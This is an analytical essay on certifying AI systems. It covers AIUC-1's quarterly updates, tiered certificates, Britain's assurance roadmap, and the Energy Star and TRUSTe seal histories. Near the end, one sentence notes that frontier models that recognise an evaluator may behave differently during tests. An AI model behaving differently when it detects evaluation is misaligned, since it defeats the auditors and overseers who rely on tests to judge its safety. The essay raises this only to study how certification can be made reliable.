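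A trial on four systems can reveal confusing questions, but it can't establish that answering them prevents harm. Kim and colleagues say that a proper test of effectiveness would need a randomised study that followed organisations over time. Such a study would have to be large. If 10% of uncertified systems caused a serious incident each year and certification cut this to 5%, researchers would need roughly 430 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year, at the usual 5% significance level.

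### A standard that changes every quarter

EY's comments came too late for an international standard that had taken four years to write. AIUC-1, a commercial standard for AI agents, is updated every three months. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, was the first accredited auditor, and the voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first company certified, according to Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026).

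A wiki entry titled *AIUC-1* and CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* describe this year's first two updates:

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 26 requirements modified | 14 requirements and 23 controls updated or added |
| Main changes | Labels for legal, technical, operational and third-party evidence; a questionnaire to establish which requirements apply | More attention to connections with outside tools, agents' permissions and risks from suppliers |

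The first update would have helped ATB Financial, which struggled to work out what evidence it needed and was asked questions that didn't fit its system. For example, a company whose agent only answers questions about opening hours shouldn't have to document how it approves payments. Aguardic reports that this update also merged two requirements, leaving 51. The standard seems to gain material far more often than it loses it.

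The April update responds to agents' increasing use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to other software. If an agent that used to draft refund emails can now issue the refunds, an assessor has to find out which payment tools it may use, whose authority it acts under and whether the company logs each payment. According to CraftedTrust, buyers increasingly check whether tools are approved, identities are verified, actions are logged and third parties are monitored.

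Updating the requirements this quickly means that certificates soon refer to different versions. The first-quarter update changed about half of the requirements, so two companies certified six months apart may have met noticeably different standards. Buyers need to see the version on the certificate and to know when a company must meet the new requirements.

It also matters who decides on the changes. Aguardic credits the standard to a consortium of more than 100 corporate security chiefs, with technical contributors from Cisco, MITRE, Stanford and Anthropic. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that a single small company runs it commercially. Both can be true, since a company can take advice from many people and still make the final decision. A small company can correct a confusing requirement within months, but it can just as quickly relax one that deters customers. Publishing the old and new wording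 with the reason for each change would let outsiders tell which had happened.

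## Two proposals for starting small: tiered certificates and certified assessors

A new certification scheme has too few assessors and settled standards to do everything at once, so its designers have to choose where to begin. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with AI systems, requiring little for the lowest certificate and more for higher ones. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with the people who check AI systems and excludes certification of the systems themselves.

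The Digital Trust Council published *Closing the AI Trust Gap* in July 2026, and one of the paper's 17 authors is a member of the council. (The council is not the Swiss foundation that created the Digital Trust Label.) Because the council promotes certification, it has a reason to find existing arrangements inadequate, so its comparison of them deserves some scepticism.

### What ten existing instruments leave out

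The comparison covers ten instruments of different kinds, including UNESCO's guidance, the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, a safety benchmark for language models and the Swiss label. Papakonstantinou and colleagues graded each one "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. They mention eight, but their table has seven:

| Dimension | Strong | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 8 | 2 | 0 |
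| Measurement | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Coverage of the system's life cycle | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Legitimacy | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Signal to the market | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Impact | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Some of the grades are debatable. The Digital Trust Label gets "strong" for measurement, although it sets no minimum accuracy. ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none" as a market signal, although a certified company can show its certificate to any customer.

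The main finding is that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits anyone, and it doesn't depend on these grades. The hospital readmission model from the earlier example could satisfy all ten even if the nurses' calls never kept a patient out of hospital.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues set five requirements for a better scheme:

1. Its results are comparable, so that buyers can rank systems.
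2. It assesses systems in use, along with the people and procedures around them.
3. It measures benefits as well as risks.
4. The assessor has no conflict of interest with the AI industry.
5. Buyers can understand the result and act on it.

Assessing systems in use makes them hard to compare. If one readmission model is used in a city hospital and its rival in a rural one, a difference in results may come from the patients rather than the models. The proposal also doesn't say who would pay the assessor, and payment is the source of most conflicts of interest.

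### Tiers that demand more evidence

The base tier would use evidence that Papakonstantinou and colleagues say many responsible organisations already produce, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. An independent body would put this evidence into a standard form and verify it. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good outcomes, much as medicine gives more weight to randomised trials than to expert opinion. Scheduled updates would revise the thresholds as measures improve and more auditors become available. The paper doesn't specify the number of tiers, their thresholds or the time between updates.

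For the readmission model, the base tier might require the developer's existing test results. A middle tier might require a hospital to compare readmissions before and after the nurses started calling, although readmissions could have fallen for other reasons. For the top tier, the hospital could choose at random which flagged patients get a call. If 30% of flagged patients are readmitted without a call and 25% with one, a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital that flags 2,000 patients a year would take 15 months to flag the 2,500 patients needed, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

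Papakonstantinou and colleagues are optimistic in claiming that the evidence for the base tier already exists. They base this on what frontier labs produce, but the art installation in the Austrian trial had no proper technical file. Even the base tier could mean a lot of new work for small developers.

The idea of tiers comes partly from LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), the world's most widely used rating system for green buildings. A building earns credit for energy, water, materials, indoor environment and site, and can reach one of four levels without being perfect in any of these areas. Similarly, an AI system with good safety tests but no long-term evidence of benefit could get an entry-level certificate, and its developer would know what to work on next.

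Partial credit is risky where one failure can outweigh everything else. Suppose a symptom checker can earn 20 points in each of five areas and needs 60 to pass. It could pass with full marks for documentation, privacy and security even if it missed half of all emergencies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want a "risk floor", and a developer should earn points only after clearing it.

Their model for how a voluntary certificate spreads is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data. No law required it, but it became close to compulsory because large companies began to demand a SOC 2 report before buying from a supplier.

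Those buyers had a strong reason to care, because a careless supplier could leak their own customers' data. An employer choosing a program to screen applicants has less reason, since its mistakes mostly harm rejected applicants. If buyers only want a document to keep on file, their demands can also spread a poor certificate as easily as a good one.

### The argument for a shallow start

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want to begin with what certifiers can evaluate now, at scale. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) also favours an early start. Its members are experts brought together by a University of Toronto institute, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum. They expect the first widely used certificates to be "undoubtedly" incomplete but still a substantial improvement. The argument for a shallow first scheme has four premises:

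1. Competent assessors are scarce.
2. Many measures of trustworthiness are immature.
3. Small developers can't bear heavy costs.
4. Only use will show which requirements matter.

So, the argument goes, a first scheme should ask for little, check it lightly and improve with experience.

British assurance firms report difficulty finding people who combine knowledge of machine learning, law and standards. This shortage of assessors is a reason to keep the scheme small, but a small scheme can still check systems thoroughly. Suppose a country has 100 good assessors who can each spend 1,500 hours a year on assessments. Each year, they could give 3,000 systems a light check of 50 hours each or 300 systems a thorough check of 500 hours each. If only about 300 of the 3,000 systems could injure someone or deprive them of a job, the assessors should probably check those thoroughly and leave the rest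 to self-declaration.

Immature measures are also a problem. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The Certification Working Group adds that data change after release and that developers build on ready-made models created for no particular use. But some measures are mature. For example, TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors can already establish a limit on the error rate of a program with a narrow use. A first scheme can leave out whatever nobody yet knows how to measure and still test the rest properly.

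The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, as an example of the costs of certification. A 2021 survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed away because of the expense. A fixed fee is hardest on small firms because they have fewer customers to spread it over. However, a program that misses a fracture harms the patient just as much when its developer is small. A subsidy for small developers would address the cost without lowering the requirements for dangerous products.

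The best reason to start early is that designers can't foresee everything. The bank in the Canadian pilot couldn't be sure it had a complete list of its own AI models. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) describes effective schemes as adaptable, with metrics that their owners can update. But certifiers learn only about what they check. If they just read documents, they will learn which questions confuse applicants but not which answers are false.

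They could therefore check every system lightly and a random sample in depth. If 20 of 200 certified systems don't deserve their certificates, a sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one. The scheme's owner can then find out what the light check missed and add a requirement that would have caught it. The four premises make a good case for starting soon with few requirements, but a weaker one for checking those requirements lightly.

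### Britain's plan to start with the assessors

The roadmap deals with an earlier problem, which is that buyers of AI assurance can't tell whether it is any good. The department counted 524 companies in the British market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Some certificates for their staff exist, but no accredited organisation issues them, and their quality is hard to judge. The department considered three remedies:

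| Option | What it would attest | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | A person has the skills to assess AI | Clients can recognise competent assessors | It needs training courses and agreement on what the profession covers |
| Certify processes | A method, such as a bias audit, meets a standard | Different firms provide a consistent service | It is slow and costly, and methods are still changing |
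| Accredit firms | A firm is competent, impartial and consistent | The national accreditation service vouches for the firm | Few suitable standards exist |

The department put professionals first because it thought the market was too immature to benefit fully from the other two options. It warned that certifying a process could suggest a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist. It also thought it might be too early to set up a regulated profession, so it planned to work out what skills assessors need before anyone creates a qualification.

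The worry about false consensus also applies to professionals. An examiner who asks how to test a hiring program for bias needs an agreed answer to mark against. But a qualified person can later learn a better method, whereas a firm with a certified process has a reason to keep using it. Some of what assessors need to know is older than AI. According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, an existing international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, can be applied to AI, though people disagree about whether it is enough.

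Research done with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for the roadmap found that AI auditors need to understand a system's effects on society and the sector that uses it, as well as its technical compliance. Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because practical courses are rare and expensive.

Meanwhile, the national accreditation service, UKAS, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit recognised in 2023 that it is difficult to decide how strict the requirements for accreditation should be, because they need to exclude incompetent certifiers without keeping out start-ups that may have better testing methods than the established firms.

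### What has happened since the roadmap

The government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. The consortium's tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assessors need from developers. techUK, a technology trade association, leads the industry advisory group, which represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). These companies know what is practical, but some of them will be assessed themselves and may prefer less demanding assessors.

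In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department behind the roadmap. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and a new office for the prime minister. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes a more scattered arrangement, with the business department overseeing AI adoption and the culture department overseeing an AI incubator. One consultant who works with the government told Ball they expected to get nothing done before September or October.

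techUK's *One year on* (2026), published for a meeting on 28 September, described all three of the consortium's tasks as under way. The sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body. The roadmap had promised that an £11 million fund for new assurance methods would open in spring 2026, but the September meeting was still due to discuss what it should pay for as it opened. A new Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, is working on comparable measurements. The change of government can't explain all of the delay, because the consortium started only about six weeks before it.

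### Which approach teaches more

Certifiers would probably learn more in the first year from offering a weak certificate for systems than from offering a qualification for assessors. Each application would show which evidence developers have, what it costs to collect and where the criteria are unclear. Britain has spent a year on its framework without producing any such cases. Real assessments are also the obvious source of questions for an assessors' exam.

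But unskilled assessors can draw the wrong lessons. If they approve a readmission model whose developer chose a flattering fairness metric, their records will make the fairness requirement look effective. A scheme can look for this problem by having two people assess the same system separately. If each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of systems. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree on about 90%. This comparison shows whether assessors need more training or clearer criteria, but it doesn't catch mistakes that both make for the same reason, such as trusting the same misleading document.

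If the assessor qualification is slow to develop, buyers stay where they were, but a weak certificate can persuade people to rely on a bad system. A pilot should therefore issue only narrow certificates, limit them to a few developers and professional buyers, and offer no public logo. The assessors would gain experience, and the consortium could use their disagreements to decide what the qualification should test. The roadmap allows for this combination, since it describes its own approach as a complement to product certification if a scheme emerges.

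### When the floor becomes a ceiling

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that under existing rules, a developer that has met the minimum standard gains little by going further. They propose higher tiers of certification that buyers can see and reward.

Their base tier has the same weakness. If it costs $20,000 and the next tier costs $150,000, a developer will move up only if customers will pay at least $130,000 more in total for the better certificate. If buyers ask only whether a product is certified, they will pay nothing extra, and every developer will stay at the base tier.

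Raising the base tier on a schedule is a better answer because it doesn't depend on buyers noticing the difference. But certified companies will object to every increase, and a certification body that lives on their fees will be tempted to give in. The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI even though they were law. A scheme could make postponement harder by giving every certificate an expiry date and publishing the next requirements before it sells the first certificate. It would still need a way to drop requirements that turn out to be useless.

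Papakonstantinou and colleagues also concede that buyers may not care enough, because price, speed and brand decide many purchases. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture capital practitioners thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good. That suggests some investors would use a certificate, though their survey answers don't commit them to doing so. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the certificate written into procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks, where it would affect decisions even if most buyers never thought about it.

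### Certification or law

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the US Senate for binding government safety standards for advanced AI and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as technology companies allow. Voluntary certification has the same limit, because developers with the most to hide can choose not to apply. Private certifiers also lack the democratic authority of law.

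Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that law has more force and legitimacy, but argue that it changes too slowly to shape a fast-moving market. They want law to set minimum requirements, standards to put those requirements in technical terms, and certifiers to check systems against the standards. In June 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot along these lines, in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet objectives defined by the state.

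The point about speed is only partly right. The American disclosure rule for health software took effect within a year of publication, and much of the EU's delay came from missing standards, which certifiers also need. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The more serious danger is that companies will point to a weak voluntary certificate as proof that they need no law. A scheme's owner could reduce this danger by stating that a certificate is not evidence of legal compliance, and by giving legislators its records of failures.

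Law also needs competent assessors. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that the country's early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan promised to legislate where necessary, without relying on law alone. This history supports training assessors early, whether they later work for a regulator or a certification body.

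### What governments have to supply

The Certification Working Group thinks governments must first decide what certification is for. Standards committees can describe how to manage a risk but have no mandate to decide how society should weigh safety against cost. Without that decision, developers can choose whichever framework suits them, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch has catalogued more than 170 for ethical AI. Governments also need to hire people who understand both AI and certification, and to fund research into better tests. Until those tests exist, the group would rely on process reviews, impact assessments and continued checks after certification.

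Finally, governments can create demand, since certifiers won't invest in staff and tools unless they expect customers. The group suggests that a large agency announce a preference for certified systems, even if it takes effect only a year or two later. Some of the group's members work for firms that sell AI assurance, such as EY and Armilla, and would profit from this. The suggestion is still sensible as long as the objectives come before the demand, because otherwise certifiers will compete to supply whatever certificate is cheapest to get.

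The United States may soon test what happens when audits come before standards for auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, although its September accord with AI companies left open who counts as qualified or independent.

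## Energy Star and TRUSTe: two marks that began with light checks

A scheme that starts with light checks depends on somebody tightening them later. Two American marks from the 1990s started this way. Energy Star, a label for energy-efficient products, let most manufacturers certify their own products until 2011, when it began requiring independent tests. TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, relied largely on applicants' own statements, and the sites that carried it turned out to be less trustworthy than those that didn't.

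### A petrol-powered alarm clock

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Energy Department joined it in 1996. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models. For most of them, the manufacturer had reported the product's energy use on a form and declared that the product met the criteria. The label was valuable because federal agencies generally had to buy products with it or with a similar federal designation, and the government had set aside nearly $300 million for rebates on efficient appliances.

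Investigators from the GAO, Congress's audit office, tested Energy Star by setting up four fake companies, with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitting 20 products that did not exist (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). Officials certified 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

The oddest product was a clock radio called Black Gold, which the application described as petrol-powered, "surprisingly quiet" and the size of a small generator. The automated system flagged only unusual energy figures, and EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description. An air cleaner also got the label, although the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials questioned a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than the best one on their list, but they accepted an email from the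 fake company confirming the figure.

The programme required outside verification for only four of the 20 products. Officials checked two of them, a fan and a light bulb, with the outside body and rejected both. They accepted the fake company's claims about the air cleaner without checking and never responded about a string of lights. Of the 16 products that needed no outside check, they certified 14 and rejected none.

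The test showed that a fraudster could get the label, but it did not measure how many real manufacturers had cheated. The GAO did not test the checks on products already in shops, and some of those checks worked. For example, manufacturers tested their competitors' appliances, and the Energy Department ordered LG to remove the label from some refrigerators after rivals complained. But the EPA itself tested no labelled products before 2002, and only 244 models between then and 2009.

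### A laboratory test before the label

EPA's inspector general warned in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification worked. In September 2009, six months before the GAO published its results, EPA and the Energy Department had already agreed to require laboratory tests. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program* credits the GAO with getting the agencies to act quickly. The column is not a neutral source, because the committee's ranking member had asked for the covert test, but the timing fits its account, since the agencies had known about the problem for years and fixed it within ten months of the alarm clock becoming public.

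Since 1 January 2011, an accredited laboratory has had to test each new product, and an independent certification body has had to certify the results, before the manufacturer can use the Energy Star label (GAO, *Energy Star*, 2011). According to EPA's *2011 Achievements in Brief*, nearly 400 laboratories and 21 certification bodies had joined by the end of the first year, with over 15,000 products certified. A shortage of assessors is one of the main arguments for starting with light checks in AI, but Energy Star found enough within a year or so, probably because many laboratories already knew how to measure appliances.

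Certification bodies also test products after they go on sale, taking them from shops or warehouses where possible. The manufacturer pays for the test but can't choose the unit. A model that fails loses the label, according to EPA's *Verification Testing of Products*. For some categories, such as boilers, EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* sets a minimum of 10% of models. EPA can nominate up to half of the models tested, and the certification body picks the rest at random. If 10% of models are tested at random each year, a model that would fail has only a 27% chance of being caught over three years on sale. Nominations improve the odds because they can target products with earlier failures or high sales, and manufacturers can request tests of rivals' products.

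The agencies also agreed on when to make the criteria stricter. They would review the criteria for home appliances at least every three years, or sooner if labelled models reached about 35% of the market. EPA had estimated that more than 87% of standard dishwashers would meet one set of criteria, so it wrote a stricter set that only about 21% would meet. An AI scheme could use a similar trigger to stop its lowest tier from becoming a permanent standard.

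The GAO interviewed 23 manufacturers after the changes, and although 18 were satisfied with the programme, almost all said that taking part had become more expensive. Some small companies expected to certify fewer products. Manufacturers also had no independent body to appeal to if EPA disqualified a product by mistake. About half thought a new "Most Efficient" award might harm the programme, and a few said it would make the ordinary label look second-class. Tiered certificates for AI would probably draw the same complaint, though 23 interviews are too few to establish how common it is.

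### Failures since 2011

Certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023 and EPA disqualified 74, for a compliance rate of 94%, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013) reports a rate of 93% for 2012.

These figures don't show how much the new rules helped, because nobody had measured compliance across the programme before 2011. They also don't show that quality stayed the same after 2012, since the criteria became stricter in the meantime. The 6% failure rate is probably higher than the rate for all labelled products, because EPA can nominate models it suspects. EPA's summary doesn't separate the nominated half from the random half, but if they failed 9% and 3% of the time, the total would be 6%.

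Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications but only 132 of the 1,218 tests. Some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year, so these figures don't give an exact failure rate, but lighting clearly did much worse than everything else. EPA already knew that bulbs were a problem. From 2013, when a compact fluorescent bulb failed, it required extra tests of other models from the same factory owner. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page* reports that disqualifications of compact fluorescent bulbs then fell "meaningfully". Because it had test results, EPA could require the extra tests only where a bulb had failed, instead of requiring them of everyone or no one.

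### A seal for websites

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit. At first it required only that a website have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. It later added requirements but still relied mainly on sites' own assessments and complaints from users. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulation.

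*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically. It gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware, and it checked for scams and links to other bad sites. A site that failed these tests counted as untrustworthy.

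| Type of site | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One site with the seal, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and signing up there brought 485 emails a week.

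A site with forms and downloads has more ways to fail such tests than a plain-text page, and it may also be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads, and those with the TRUSTe seal still did worse. A bigger concern is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so some of the 50 may have qualified for their seals. But a visitor who saw the seal probably took it as a sign of a decent business.

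Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe objected to his method, saying that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would err towards trusting them. It added that two of the four bad sites he had named had left the programme and that a third had been on its list by mistake. Without those three, 47 of the remaining 921 sites, or 5.1%, would still be bad. If SiteAdvisor was too harsh, it was presumably also too harsh on sites without the seal.

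BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to join a local branch and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its result looks much better, but a random group of 287 average sites would do at least as well about 7% of the time. The advantage also disappears in Edelman's figures for sites with forms or downloads. The stricter process had drawbacks: applications piled up, only 631 sites ever got the seal, and BBBOnLine eventually closed it to new applicants.

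### Who gains most from an unchecked seal

Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the people its maker least wants. In the market for lemons, good sellers leave. An unchecked seal also gives bad sellers an extra reason to join.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 websites, 900 are honest and 100 secretly sell their users' email addresses. A seal costs $1,000 a year, involves no checks and brings each site that buys it 1,000 more sign-ups. A typical honest site earns 50 cents from each new user, or $500, so the seal isn't worth buying. A dishonest site earns another dollar per user by selling the address, for a total of $1,500, or a $500 profit after the fee.

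Suppose 90 honest sites with unusually profitable customers buy the seal, along with 60 of the dishonest ones. Then 40% of the sites with the seal are dishonest (60 of 150), compared with about 5% of those without it (40 of 850). Visitors would be safer if they avoided sites with the seal. Raising the fee to $1,400 would deter more of the honest sites, while a typical dishonest site would still make a profit.

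Good enough checks can fix this. Edelman shows that a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In the example, 10% of honest sites have the seal, so the checks must leave fewer than 10% of dishonest sites with it, which means rejecting more than 50 of the 60 dishonest applicants. In the earlier calculation based on Autor's prices, a free certificate could do some good even if two in three bad systems passed, but that assumed every developer applied. Sloppy checks do more damage when bad developers are more likely than good ones to apply.

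TRUSTe's actual figures were less extreme, but its seal failed the same test. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

Visitors should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and then nobody would pay for it. Edelman suggests that some people learn slowly and keep trusting a seal because of the good sites that had it first. His historical figures fit this explanation. The untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the main comparison covers only the most visited sites.) But Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he applied recent ones to the old member lists. If bad sites from 1998 had since closed, the early years would look better than they were.

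### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member annually. In its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying some clients whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit.

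TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that the skipped reviews were less than 10% of the total. They involved clients with multi-year contracts, most of whom TRUSTe had reviewed every other year, as Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014) reports. This makes the lapse look less serious, but a website can change how it handles people's data in a day, and visitors could not tell which seals were overdue for review.

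TRUSTe agreed to settle in November 2014 and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped review. The settlement barred it from misrepresenting how it certified companies, and the FTC also required more detailed reports on its programme for children's privacy. But the case was about broken promises rather than weak criteria, and a regulator that only enforces a certifier's promises gives certifiers a reason to promise less. If TRUSTe had promised a review every two years and carried it out, the FTC would have had much less to complain about, even if the sites with the seal were no better.

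### Why Energy Star recovered

Outsiders exposed both marks, so exposure alone can't explain why only one recovered. The two differed in other ways:

| | Energy Star | TRUSTe |
|---|---|---|
| Who exposed the problem | GAO, using invented products | Edelman, using another company's ratings |
| Who set the rules | Government agencies funded by Congress | An organisation paid by the sites it certified |
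| What the public could see | Yearly test results since 2011 and a list of disqualified products | Reports on complaints, with no update for almost two years |
| Certificates withdrawn | 53 in 2011 and 74 in 2023 | Two in its first ten years |

The source of funding probably mattered most. EPA loses no income when it disqualifies a light bulb, whereas TRUSTe lost a fee whenever it turned a site away. Of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe received from January 2003 onwards, it decided that none required a member to change anything. Energy Star still has some of this conflict, because manufacturers pay the certification bodies that test their products. But EPA decides on disqualifications and can nominate up to half the models for testing, so a lenient certification body can't protect its customers completely.

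EPA also had leverage over manufacturers. It has no statutory power to punish a company for breaking Energy Star's rules, so it relies on its ownership of the trademark. In 2010 it told manufacturers to accept the new testing terms by 30 November or leave the programme. Most could not easily leave, because shops, rebate schemes and government buyers wanted the label. TRUSTe controlled its seal too, but a website that disliked stricter rules could drop the seal and carry on trading. The owner of a voluntary AI certificate will be in TRUSTe's position until important buyers ask for the certificate.

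Energy Star had leverage and public funding, but for its first 18 years these weren't enough to make its checks rigorous. EPA could have required laboratory tests much earlier, and its own inspector general gave it good reason to in 2007. We can't tell from two cases how much of the eventual repair was due to public embarrassment, but that pressure is cheap to create. The owner of a new scheme could pay someone to submit 20 false applications in the first year and promise in advance to publish how many got through.

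Energy Star's checks could also weaken again. The latest results in EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* are for 2023. Freedman (2026) reports in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* that EPA and the Energy Department were finalising a transition plan for the programme in September 2026.

### Refrigerators, websites and AI systems

Energy Star had an easier job than an AI certifier will have. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use under standard conditions and compare it with a limit, whereas measuring an AI system's reliability can take hundreds of cases with known answers, even for one narrow use. A competitor can also buy a refrigerator and test it, but a program that screens applicants for a single employer is not sold to the public.

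The GAO's 2010 report mentions findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate the results of energy tests. Frontier models that recognise an evaluator create a similar problem, because they may behave differently during a test.

AI systems are more like the websites TRUSTe certified than like refrigerators, because they are updated after certification. A refrigerator that passes in March will use about as much electricity in April, so testing a sample of refrigerator models each year works reasonably well. An AI developer can replace a certified system overnight, so even the annual reviews that TRUSTe promised would come too late.

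Mistakes in certifying AI systems can also do more harm. Energy Star could rely on manufacturers' own claims for 18 years without seriously harming anyone, because an undeserved label on a refrigerator adds only a little to the electricity bill. Within a week of its release, a wrongly certified symptom checker could tell someone having a heart attack to stay home.
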